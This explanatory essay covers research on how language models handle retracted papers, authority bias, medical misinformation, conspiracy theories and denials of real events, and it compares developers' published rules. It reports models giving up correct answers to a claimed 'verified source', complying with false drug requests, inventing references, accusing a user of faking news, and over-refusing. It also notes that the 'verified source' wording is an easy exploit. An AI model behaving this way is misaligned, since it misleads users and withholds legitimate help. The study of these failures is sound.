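A claim often keeps influencing people after it is corrected, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin reported that paint and gas cylinders had been in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. People who had read the correction still relied on the flammable materials to answer questions about the fire about as much as people who had not. They relied on the materials less if the bulletins supplied another cause, such as arson.

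Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies of 6,527 people in 2020 and found that corrections removed most of the misinformation's influence, leaving a correlation of only about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the misinformation had come from a credible source, and better when the same source issued the correction. A false claim from a credentialed official may therefore be harder to correct than the same claim from a stranger.

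The warehouse experiment also suggests that "those are two irrigated fields in Colorado" should work better as a correction than "that photograph has been debunked", because it gives people another explanation to replace the craft.

### What models recall about retracted papers

Language models often fail to mention that a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models had no web access, but all the retractions came at least nine months before their training cut-offs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. Even when the models were right, they usually got the details of the retraction wrong.

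The models seldom made the opposite mistake of reporting a retraction that hadn't happened. When Thelwall gave them papers from a set of about 34,000 that were still in good standing, they did so in about one answer in a thousand.

An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether GPT-4o-mini would take retractions into account without being prompted to. The researchers asked it to rate the quality of 217 retracted or disputed papers, 30 times each, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction. They then asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. About two thirds of the answers were at least partly positive.

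Some of those answers may have been right, since a retracted claim can still be true. But the model also endorsed a claim about the earliest known cheetah that was based on a forged fossil. It consistently doubted retracted Covid-19 claims about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination, however. It may have learned that caution from the widespread public argument or from safety training, rather than from the retraction notices.

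### Whether web search helps

Commercial chatbots do better, though far from perfectly. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one:

| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
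| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The retracted paper was the right answer to these questions, so the mistake was leaving out the warning that it had been retracted. DeepSeek avoided retracted papers only because it made up nearly all of its references.

In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including Wakefield's, for their study *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research did not get all five right for any paper. The researchers suspect that these tools search fixed databases that are updated too rarely.

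Chatbots can also judge whether a paper has been retracted by its author's reputation. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list that included 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. It is reasonable for an assistant to be suspicious of Boldt's remaining papers, but not to tell a user that a journal has retracted them.

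The clearest evidence that better retrieval helps comes from a change to Consensus, an AI research tool. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that in June 2025 journalists asked four such tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited five of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, and in August it cited only five.

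Searching the open web seems to help too, because it can turn up news of a retraction as well as the paper. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay tested AI tools on a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search widely before answering, flagged both retractions. Ai2's tool explained the famous retraction but summarised the obscure paper without a warning. Tay tested only two papers, and none of these studies compared the same model with and without search, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The tests also predate the assistants that most people used by late 2026.

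Search can't help an assistant detect a retraction if the assistant doesn't use it. When Tay uploaded a retracted paper and asked for a summary, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no warning, even when the publisher had stamped "RETRACTED" across the pages.

### Why the notice gets lost

A retracted claim usually survives in the original paper, copies on other websites, news stories and later papers that cite it, while the retraction may appear only in one short notice. Gracia estimated that peS2o, a public collection of scientific text that developers use to train models, contained about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. In a separate sample of retracted papers, more than half had received new citations at least a year after the retraction.

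Training text of this kind repeats the claim and may never mention the withdrawal. This likely explains some of the models' poor recall, but probably not all of it. The papers in Thelwall's test were so prominent that news of the retractions was very likely in the models' training data. He suggests that the models may not have retained this news, or may have stored it in a way that a title and abstract rarely retrieve.

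Searching for sources can also lead an assistant to retracted papers. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, points out that search software selects documents by their relevance to the question, not by the state of the evidence. A question worded like the claim will tend to bring up papers that support it. An old copy of a retracted paper may carry no notice, in which case the assistant sees a real journal article with no sign that anything is wrong.

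Models can use a correction notice when they have one. Gracia showed five models 59 passages of EU law in their original and corrected versions and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version was labeled with its date and as the original or the correction, they chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. The test was easy, since the labels nearly gave away the answer, and it used laws rather than papers. An AI model made most of the study's judgments, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. Still, the result suggests that attaching the retraction notice to every copy of a paper would fix much of the problem.

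Deleting retracted papers would be a mistake for a general assistant, as Labenbacher and colleagues recognise, because people have good reasons to ask about them. A parent who has heard of Wakefield's study, for example, needs an assistant that can explain what Wakefield claimed and what happened to the study. Deletion would be simpler, and it suits a tool that compiles medical evidence.

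## How language models respond to claims from authorities

Language models often abandon a correct answer when told that an authority favours a wrong one. Researchers have measured this mainly with exam and trivia questions, where mistakes are easy to count, and much less with contested claims by named officials.

### How much rank sways a model

Mammen and colleagues gave 11 models multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering algebra, law and medicine. They asked each question nine times: once on its own, four times with a hint naming the right answer, and four times with a hint naming a wrong one. Each hint was a single line giving a person's rank and favoured answer, but no reasons. In medicine, the four ranks ran from first-year student to board-certified physician.

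One of the clearest results came from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on the medical exam questions in the MedQA dataset. It answered 54.3% of them correctly without a hint. The hints changed that score by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Who gave the hint | Hint was right | Hint was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
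| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

A physician's wrong hint cut the model's score to 18.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drop was nearly four times as large as the one caused by a chief resident's wrong hint, although a chief resident is a qualified doctor at or near the end of specialist training. Students and residents have also usually studied for such exams more recently than practising physicians. The physician's advantage on these questions may therefore be much smaller than the model's behaviour implies.

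The model made the opposite mistake with the first-year student, sometimes rejecting a correct answer, apparently because a beginner gave it. This is as much an error as accepting a wrong answer from a physician. When the student named the right answer, the model's score fell by 12.7 points, and two of Google's Gemma models lost eight or nine points.

Deferring to physicians helps the model if they are right often enough and harms it otherwise. If the physician were right 90% of the time, the model would score about 85% with the hints, far better than it does alone. It would benefit from the hints as long as the physician was right at least 48% of the time. The first-year student's hints would lower its score no matter how reliable the student was.

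Switching to an expert's answer can also be sound reasoning. Suppose a model gives option A 60%, B 10%, and C and D 15% each, and is then told that a physician chose B. If physicians choose the right option 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, B rises to about 65%, so the model should switch. But if it had started with 97% on A and 1% on each of the others, B would rise only to about 15%, and the model should keep its answer. Researchers need to record the model's probabilities before showing it the expert's answer to distinguish sensible deference from authority bias.

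Mammen and colleagues measured how sure the models were by using entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly across the options. If p is the probability of each option, the entropy H is:

H = −Σ p log p

Four options at 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum. The entropy falls to 1.36 bits if one option has 70% and the others 10% each, and to 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the others 1% each.

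DeepSeek's average entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, rose by 0.131 when the first-year student backed a wrong answer. It fell by 0.261 when the physician did, even though more than four fifths of the model's answers were then wrong. A safeguard that flags answers when a model's internal probabilities are spread out would therefore tend to miss mistakes caused by a physician's endorsement. But on the algebra questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's uncertainty rose when a professor backed a wrong answer, though by less than when a high-school student did.

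These models were small, and several scored close to chance without a hint, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which got 25.7% on MedQA. A model that can only guess is right to follow a physician. The researchers also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting the models write replies, so the results probably show how reasoning models behave when they can't reason first.

### Verified sources and confident users

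Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested eight models, three of them commercial, and let them answer trivia questions in their own words. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly, added a note beginning "According to the verified source, the answer is", and completed it with a wrong answer. They then counted how many of the model's correct answers flipped to the wrong one. They also tried a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", followed by the same wrong answer:

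| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | User's effect as a share of the source's |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | About the same |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

The last column compares how much each speaker raised the rate of wrong answers on a shared set of 1,024 questions.

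Grok-4.20 got 9.4% of the questions wrong without a note and 88.9% wrong when the source backed a wrong answer. The five open-weight models also followed the source on questions of everyday physical common sense. On 200 such questions that each had answered correctly, Qwen3.5 adopted the source's wrong answer 57% of the time, and the other four did so at least 87% of the time.

The researchers tested four wordings on the open models, each naming the same wrong answer. In every model, a hedged suggestion caused the fewest flips and a "verified source" the most, though the order of the other two varied. Because the wording made a difference, the mere mention of another answer doesn't explain these results.

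Gemini-3.1-Pro was a real exception, since the same note changed the answers of every other model. But the researchers could classify only about 77% of its answers, and the flip rate leaves out the rest. The test also could not show whether Gemini uses sources well. Gemini got only about 3% of the questions wrong without a note, so a correct source had almost nothing to improve. A model that ignored every source would also have a flip rate near zero, but it would answer questions about recent events poorly.

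The results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 show why deference to sources and agreement with users need separate tests. Both models almost completely ignored the expert user but often followed the source. A developer who tested only whether users could talk them out of correct answers would have missed their deference to sources. The difference is probably partly because developers have worked to stop models from giving in to users while also training them to rely on search results and other outside text.

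Part of the difference may come from wording, because "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". But Kumar and Chopra also found evidence inside three of the open models that the speaker matters. Suppressing the internal signal for a source's endorsement reduced deference to sources more than agreement with users, and suppressing the signal for a user's endorsement did the reverse.

Some models give in even to users who cite no source. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes a test of five older GPT and Llama models that could match brand-name drugs to their generic names. In one request, the researchers claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen, the same drug, instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* quotes the study's finding that models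 initially complied with up to 100% of such requests.

The gap between users and sources is easy to exploit, because a user can cite a "verified source" as easily as they can claim to be an expert. If the trivia results carry over to other subjects, a user who claims to be an intelligence officer might fail to convince GPT-5.4 that the government holds alien craft. They might do much better by writing that a verified intelligence source had confirmed it, even though this would give the model no more evidence.

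### The setting in which a medical claim appears

A claim can also gain authority from the kind of document that contains it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study published by *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026. They used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million queries, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.

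HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that language models accepted 31.7% of false medical claims when the prompt was neutral. They accepted 46.1% of those in hospital notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance, although such patients may need emergency care.

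The setting may not account for all of that difference. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of many of them, whereas the false recommendations in the hospital notes were new. A fair comparison would put the same claim in both places. Trusting a hospital note more than a Reddit post is also reasonable, because most recommendations in real notes are sound. But the researchers had asked the models to look for errors, and a model that relies on the form of the document will miss the errors that doctors make.

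Explicit endorsement by a senior doctor mattered much less than the setting. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt added that a clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation. The question also differed slightly between its two example prompts, from whether the text contained anything medically incorrect in the neutral prompt to whether the statement was correct in the other. The three-point rise is therefore weak evidence of authority bias.

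Adding to the prompt that many people supported the claim had the opposite effect, reducing acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. The models may have learned that people often say "everyone agrees" when they lack a better argument. They seem not to have learned to discount "a senior doctor agrees" in the same way, although it also leaves out the evidence.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a much smaller model, accepted more than 60%. Models trained specifically for medicine often did worse than general ones. One of these, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer nearly everything. A perfect score for rejecting false claims therefore doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that refuses every question or ignores every source could also achieve it.

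Science-Based Medicine reports that GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest practical susceptibility of all the models in the medical study, yet in Kumar and Chopra's trivia test a "verified source" flipped 65.4% of its correct answers. This may be because the medical prompts told the model to look for errors, while the trivia prompts only asked for an answer. If so, the model can check an endorsed claim but often doesn't unless asked.

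Text that looks like a scientific paper can also mislead models. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and posted fake studies of it online. The studies cited a nonexistent university, and one line stated that the entire paper was made up. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, chatbots were nevertheless describing the condition as real within weeks.

### What the exam questions leave out

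The most obvious difference between officials' startling claims and exam questions is their prior probability. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing starts at 25% for each, so even a moderately reliable expert should change its answer. If a claim starts at one in a million, the same expert should leave it very improbable. A model that gave the expert's word equal weight in both cases could follow physicians sensibly on an exam and still be far too credulous about alien craft. A model could also resist a wrong trivia answer only because it had memorised the right one, which is weak evidence of how it would judge a claim it had never seen.

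The experiments also matched the credential to the subject. Physicians gave hints about medicine and lawyers about law, so the results don't show whether the models would give a general's opinion on vaccines less weight than a physician's. The hints included no reasons or explanation of how the speaker knew. When a real official makes a claim, an assistant usually has to consider denials, conflicting evidence and whether the official witnessed anything.

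Another difference is that the tests scored answers as right or wrong, whereas an assistant should usually give a credence for a contested claim. Suppose two models reject an official's claim, but the official's name raises one model's credence from 1% to 2% and the other's from 1% to 40%. A test that recorded only the verdict would give both models the same score.

Some research does use claims by politicians and governments. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories that foreign governments had spread, but did not compare how the chatbots treated the same story from different sources. *Just Asking Questions*, a study of chatbots and conspiracy theories by FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026), included two questions that named a politician as the person making the claim (listed in *Supplementary Materials for “Just Asking Questions”*). In one, the user has read a claim by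 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, that people were controlling Hurricane Milton. The other asks why Donald Trump was saying that Haitian immigrants ate cats and dogs. The researchers did not ask the same questions with the names changed, so their results can't show how much the names mattered.

### Conspiracy theories and false balance

An assistant creates false balance when it presents two positions as equally credible although the evidence strongly favours one. Such an answer is miscalibrated, though it may look modest. If the evidence supports a 2% credence in a claim, an answer that implies 50% is badly wrong even if every sentence in it is true.

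In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their audit, published by *BMJ Open* in April 2026, scored the answers for several faults, including false balance. BMJ Group's summary, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 20% highly so, but gives no separate figure for false balance. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Grok's answer about Covid-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance", because it suggested an ongoing debate over whether the vaccines protect against severe illness.

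The researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably get fewer bad answers. The chatbots did better on questions with a fixed set of answers than on open-ended ones, and best on vaccines and cancer. They seldom admitted uncertainty and refused only two questions. These models are now old, but assistants are still worth testing for false balance, which is an easy mistake to make when a dissenter has credentials. An assistant can quote the dissenter, then the mainstream view, and leave the user to assume that they have similar support.

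FitzGerald and colleagues found that chatbots handled some conspiracy theories much better than others. In late 2024, they asked seven chatbots about nine theories while posing as a casually curious user. Most chatbots usually described the theory and countered it with facts, and Perplexity did so most consistently. Google's Gemini declined to answer 36 of the questions, mostly political ones. Grok's "Fun Mode" often gave both sides and directed users who asked about the 9/11 attacks to websites that promoted the conspiracy theory.

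The chatbots countered a theory more often when the user seemed to believe it. They did so in 78% of their answers to leading questions, such as why the CIA killed President Kennedy, and in 73% of their answers to neutral ones. Sycophancy would predict the opposite, but the researchers asked only single questions and did not test whether a chatbot would eventually agree with a persistent user.

The Kennedy assassination stood out because every chatbot discussed alternative theories at length and was largely non-committal. FitzGerald and colleagues counted placing alternatives beside the official account as a problem, but they acknowledged that genuine questions remain. The Warren Commission found no evidence of a conspiracy, while a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been one, relying heavily on a sound recording. A scientific panel later rejected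 the analysis of that recording. An assistant that explained all this and said that Lee Harvey Oswald very probably acted alone would give useful context and should not lose marks for mentioning the alternatives.

The researchers recommend that chatbots learn to recognise conspiracist styles of questioning, whatever the topic, and respond with "firmly anti-conspiracist messaging". This would help with new false theories that nobody has had time to debunk, but it would also make a chatbot reject true claims that sound like conspiracy theories. In March 2013, a user who asked why the NSA was secretly collecting Americans' phone records would have been using the style the researchers want chatbots to resist. The audit could not detect this danger because it included no conspiracy claim that had turned out to be true.

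### True events that assistants have denied

Assistants have also denied real events. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and flew him out of the country. When *WIRED* asked chatbots about it that morning, ChatGPT replied that the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. Gemini confirmed the capture, and Claude did so after searching the web.

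Google's Gemini 3 had made a similar mistake in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it the year was 2025. Its training text did not extend into 2025, so it insisted the year was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it recent news articles, it accused him of faking them. It accepted the date after he turned on its search tool.

The model's training cut-off is part of the explanation. If an event is said to have happened after the training text ends, the text would contain no record of it whether or not it happened. The missing record is therefore not evidence for or against the event, but ChatGPT and Gemini 3 responded as if it were strong evidence against it.

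They also gave too little weight to what the user had told them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model put the chance that Maduro had been captured since its cut-off at one in 1,000. Perhaps one user in 100 would ask about the capture that morning if it were real, and one in 100,000 if it were not. A question about it would then have a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and raise the probability to about 50%, which is more than enough reason to search before answering.

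Training against misinformation may have made these denials more likely. "Why did the United States capture Maduro?" has the same form as "Why did the Democrats create Hurricane Milton?", a question in FitzGerald and colleagues' audit, where a factual rebuttal counted as a good answer. Even without a search, a model can distinguish the two by how likely each event was beforehand. Nobody can create a hurricane, but US forces had taken a foreign leader, Manuel Noriega of Panama, into custody in 1990. People also ask about secret weather control after many big storms, so such questions are very weak evidence that it happened.

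A language model that can read recent posts can still get the news wrong. After a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Grok told users on X that a video of the shooting had been edited as a joke and that Kirk was fine. Grok could read posts on X as they appeared, but in the first hours after an attack those posts include jokes, rumours and guesses as well as accurate reports.

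ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, gave a better answer when FitzGerald and colleagues asked it about the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. It replied that it had no information about events after September 2021 and advised the user to check reputable news outlets. The researchers classed this as avoiding the question, but the answer was accurate and, unlike ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, did not mislead the user about whether the event had happened.

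## What an assistant should say, and what its developers require

When ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Maduro, it went against the published rules of its developer, OpenAI, under which it should express uncertainty when its information may be out of date. Anthropic and xAI have also published instructions for their assistants, and the US government has set rules for the models it buys. These rules cover truth and uncertainty in some detail, but not how much an official's endorsement of a claim should count.

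### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It asks the assistant to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The facts should stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. Where no valid opposing view exists, the assistant should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality".

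OpenAI says that when a topic has several sides, the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but in many hard cases they don't. By the spring of 2020, for example, prominent scientists had condemned the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident, without much evidence against it. OpenAI doesn't explain which should prevail when the two conflict, or whether a health agency remains a reliable source after its minister has overruled its specialists.

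In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant should give a proof of Pythagoras's theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria, because it should ignore irrelevant details. The problem of credentials is similar, but a speaker's rank is sometimes relevant, and the rule can't help an assistant decide when.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes of an answer from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking leaves out how much worse each outcome is than the last, which determines when hedging makes sense. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. An assistant that is 60% sure can then expect 0.4 points from a confident answer and 0.2 from a hedged one, so it does better by sounding certain. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of −2, a confident answer is better than a hedged one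 only when the assistant is more than about 83% sure.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an 18 August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in "why is the government hiding alien craft?" OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the rules as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user or developer can override with an explicit instruction. A company could therefore build a chatbot for UFO enthusiasts on an OpenAI model and tell it to argue as a believer. OpenAI has promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

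### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, published on 21 January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when these are "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Anthropic calls it "epistemic cowardice" to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

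This wording allows Claude to tell a parent that the CDC's page on vaccines and autism is wrong, but not to discount agencies in general, because their positions are usually good evidence. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, since it talks to so many people that slightly influencing each one could affect a whole society.

What counts as a good reason to disagree with an expert remains open. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidance on weighing search results of differing reliability, and may use some guidance mainly in training without publishing it widely. The most relevant rules may therefore not be public.

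### xAI's instructions for Grok

xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which are instructions that the software places ahead of the user's message. In the spring of 2025 these told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. By July, Fortune (2025) reported, they also told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". A version from the middle of that month allowed "politically incorrect" claims if empirical evidence supported them, and ruled out anecdotes as support.

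Refusing to defer blindly is sensible, and requiring more than anecdote would count against most UFO stories. But an instruction to distrust mainstream authority gives no clear answer about Grusch. His rank makes him an authority, but he is also accusing the authorities, so Grok could follow the instruction by doubting either him or the Pentagon. A blanket assumption of bias also settles how much weight to give a whole class of sources before anyone has checked how a particular reporter knew something.

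Grok made antisemitic posts after the July change, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The timing doesn't prove that the new lines caused them. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The software developer Simon Willison found that this line was not in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who relies on published instructions to predict an assistant's behaviour assumes that those are the instructions in use.

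### The US order on "truth-seeking" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House Office of Management and Budget's guidance of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), restates the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under "ideological neutrality", they must not slant their answers towards ideological dogmas.

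Agencies had to bring existing contracts into compliance and update their policies by 11 March 2026, according to Government Executive (2025). In May the Department of Energy (2026) relayed the principles in a letter about its own purchasing. The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public, though a developer might find it easier to train one model for both markets.

OMB's wording doesn't settle whether an agency's own statements count as reliable information. Suppose the health department buys an assistant that tells staff there is no link between vaccines and autism. The priority on scientific inquiry supports that answer, but the answer contradicts the department's official position, and the department, as the customer, judges whether the assistant complies.

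### A sample reply

A user asks: "A former intelligence officer testified that the US has alien craft. Is it true?" An assistant that followed the better parts of these rules might reply:

> I think that's very unlikely, with a chance well under 1%, though nobody can calculate it exactly. You probably mean David Grusch, who told Congress under oath in July 2023 that the government was hiding craft of non-human origin. He had been an intelligence officer with high clearances, but his public evidence for the craft was what other people had told or shown him. The Pentagon office that looked into such stories found no alien technology and traced several of them to ordinary causes. That office answers to the Pentagon, so its findings don't settle the question, but no independent body has confirmed a craft either. My estimate would rise sharply if independent laboratories confirmed that an object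 from one of the sites he named was of non-human origin.

Each sentence has a separate job:

| Sentence | What it gives the user | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Very probably not…" | The present credence | The user asked whether it was true, so the answer comes first. Nobody can defend an exact prior, so the reply gives only an upper limit. |
| "You probably mean…" | What was said, when and where | The user named nobody. Stating the guess lets them correct it. |
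| "He had been…" | How the speaker could know | The credential and its limit appear together. "Public" allows for evidence he may have given in closed sessions. |
| "The Pentagon office…" | What has been checked | "Such stories" is accurate, because the office did not hear from all of Grusch's sources. |
| "That office answers…" | How far to trust the check | The user will meet this criticism elsewhere, and it is fair. |
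| "My estimate would rise…" | What would change the credence | It names a result that investigators could actually obtain. |

The reply leaves out Grusch's later second-hand story about reptilian aliens because, in an answer this short, it would mostly encourage the user to laugh at him. A longer answer should include the story, since it is some evidence of how critically he treats what people tell him.

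Leaving out the inspector general's phrase "urgent and credible" is harder to defend, because many users will have seen it. An assistant with room for another sentence should explain how little the phrase covered.

### The same question from other users

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, because Claude's way of answering works more like a policy than a single choice. The people who ask about alien craft will include believers, skeptics and people settling a bet. The assistant should give all of them the same estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, but it can vary what it explains.

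If a user writes that Grusch's claims must be true because he was under oath, the assistant can agree that he was, then point out that the people who briefed him were not under oath when they did so. A user who writes that the claims must be nonsense should get the same estimate, along with the facts in Grusch's favor, which are that he did hold those posts and that his complaint about concealment was serious enough for the inspector general to act on.

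OpenAI has separate guidance for users who show signs of delusion, such as someone who thinks newsreaders can hear their thoughts. Believing a decorated officer's sworn testimony is not a sign of delusion, and an assistant that responded with a crisis line number would insult the user.

A worried parent is more likely to ask about vaccines than about alien craft. OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm. An assistant could misapply this by adding doubts that the evidence doesn't support. When the stakes are high, an assistant should check its answer again and describe the remaining doubt precisely. High stakes don't make a link between MMR and autism more likely, and a vague "it has not been ruled out" could lead a parent to leave a child unprotected against measles. The reply should present the studies first and then the CDC's position,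 and suggest asking the child's doctor about anything specific to the child.

Suppose a novelist wants a speech in which a general reveals the craft to the Senate. The assistant should write it convincingly and without a disclaimer in every paragraph. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, not performative ones, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. OpenAI likewise exempts creative work from its rule on objectivity. If the novelist then asks whether anything like this has happened, the question is sincere, and the assistant should give its ordinary answer. An invented speaker is also better than a real one, because a polished speech under Grusch's name could later circulate as a real transcript.

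### Whether to give a number

OpenAI wants assistants to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so it would probably cut "well under 1%" from the sample reply. The case for this rule is that a percentage looks like a measurement, but a model's stated confidence isn't one.

But people read the same words very differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the sentence.

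American intelligence agencies have since given such phrases fixed meanings, and "very unlikely" now means 5 to 20%. The UN's climate panel uses the same phrase for anything up to 10%. A reader who took "very unlikely" in the intelligence sense would assign alien craft at least five times the probability in the sample reply. This is a serious flaw for extraordinary claims, because ordinary English has few ways to distinguish one chance in 20 from one in a million.

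Stating a probability in both words and numbers is better than using either alone. In a study across 24 countries, published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers came closer to the intended meaning of the climate panel's phrases when the numerical range appeared beside the words. An upper limit or a range also avoids most of the false precision that worries OpenAI. If an assistant has no basis for even a rough range, it should say so rather than make one up.

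### Whether neutrality forbids a verdict

Developers ask their assistants to stay neutral on contested subjects, and both alien craft and vaccines are contested. An assistant could conclude that it should only describe each side. This approach has some merit, because an assistant may give the same verdict to hundreds of millions of people. In 2020, a neutral description of the theories about Covid-19 would have been more accurate than the verdict many institutions gave.

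The published rules don't require such silence on factual questions. OpenAI tells the assistant to present perspectives on most moral questions without taking a stance, but to follow the evidence on factual ones. Anthropic explicitly allows Claude to assert that some things are false. This distinction works for most startling claims. An assistant can answer the factual question of whether the government holds alien craft, and set out the arguments on how much secrecy Congress should tolerate, which is a question about values.

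If an assistant withheld its verdict just because a claim was controversial, anyone could stop it from giving one by starting a controversy. A minister who disliked a scientific finding would only have to dispute it publicly, and the assistant would switch from describing the evidence to describing two sides.

The mistake in 2020 was to give a verdict that was too strong, and a more cautious verdict would have been right.

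### Whether to mention the credential

Journalists and doctors sometimes worry that describing a fringe figure's credentials makes their claim more persuasive. The worry is reasonable, since corrections work less well on misinformation from credible sources. An assistant that begins by mentioning an official's fourteen years of intelligence service makes its own correction less effective.

In the sample case, though, the user already knows that the speaker was an intelligence officer. A reply that ignores this doesn't address the user's main reason for believing the claim, and a suspicious user may think the assistant is hiding something. The reply should name the credential and explain in the same sentence what it covers. For example, "He had high clearances, but his evidence came from other people" acknowledges his rank without treating it as a substitute for knowledge.

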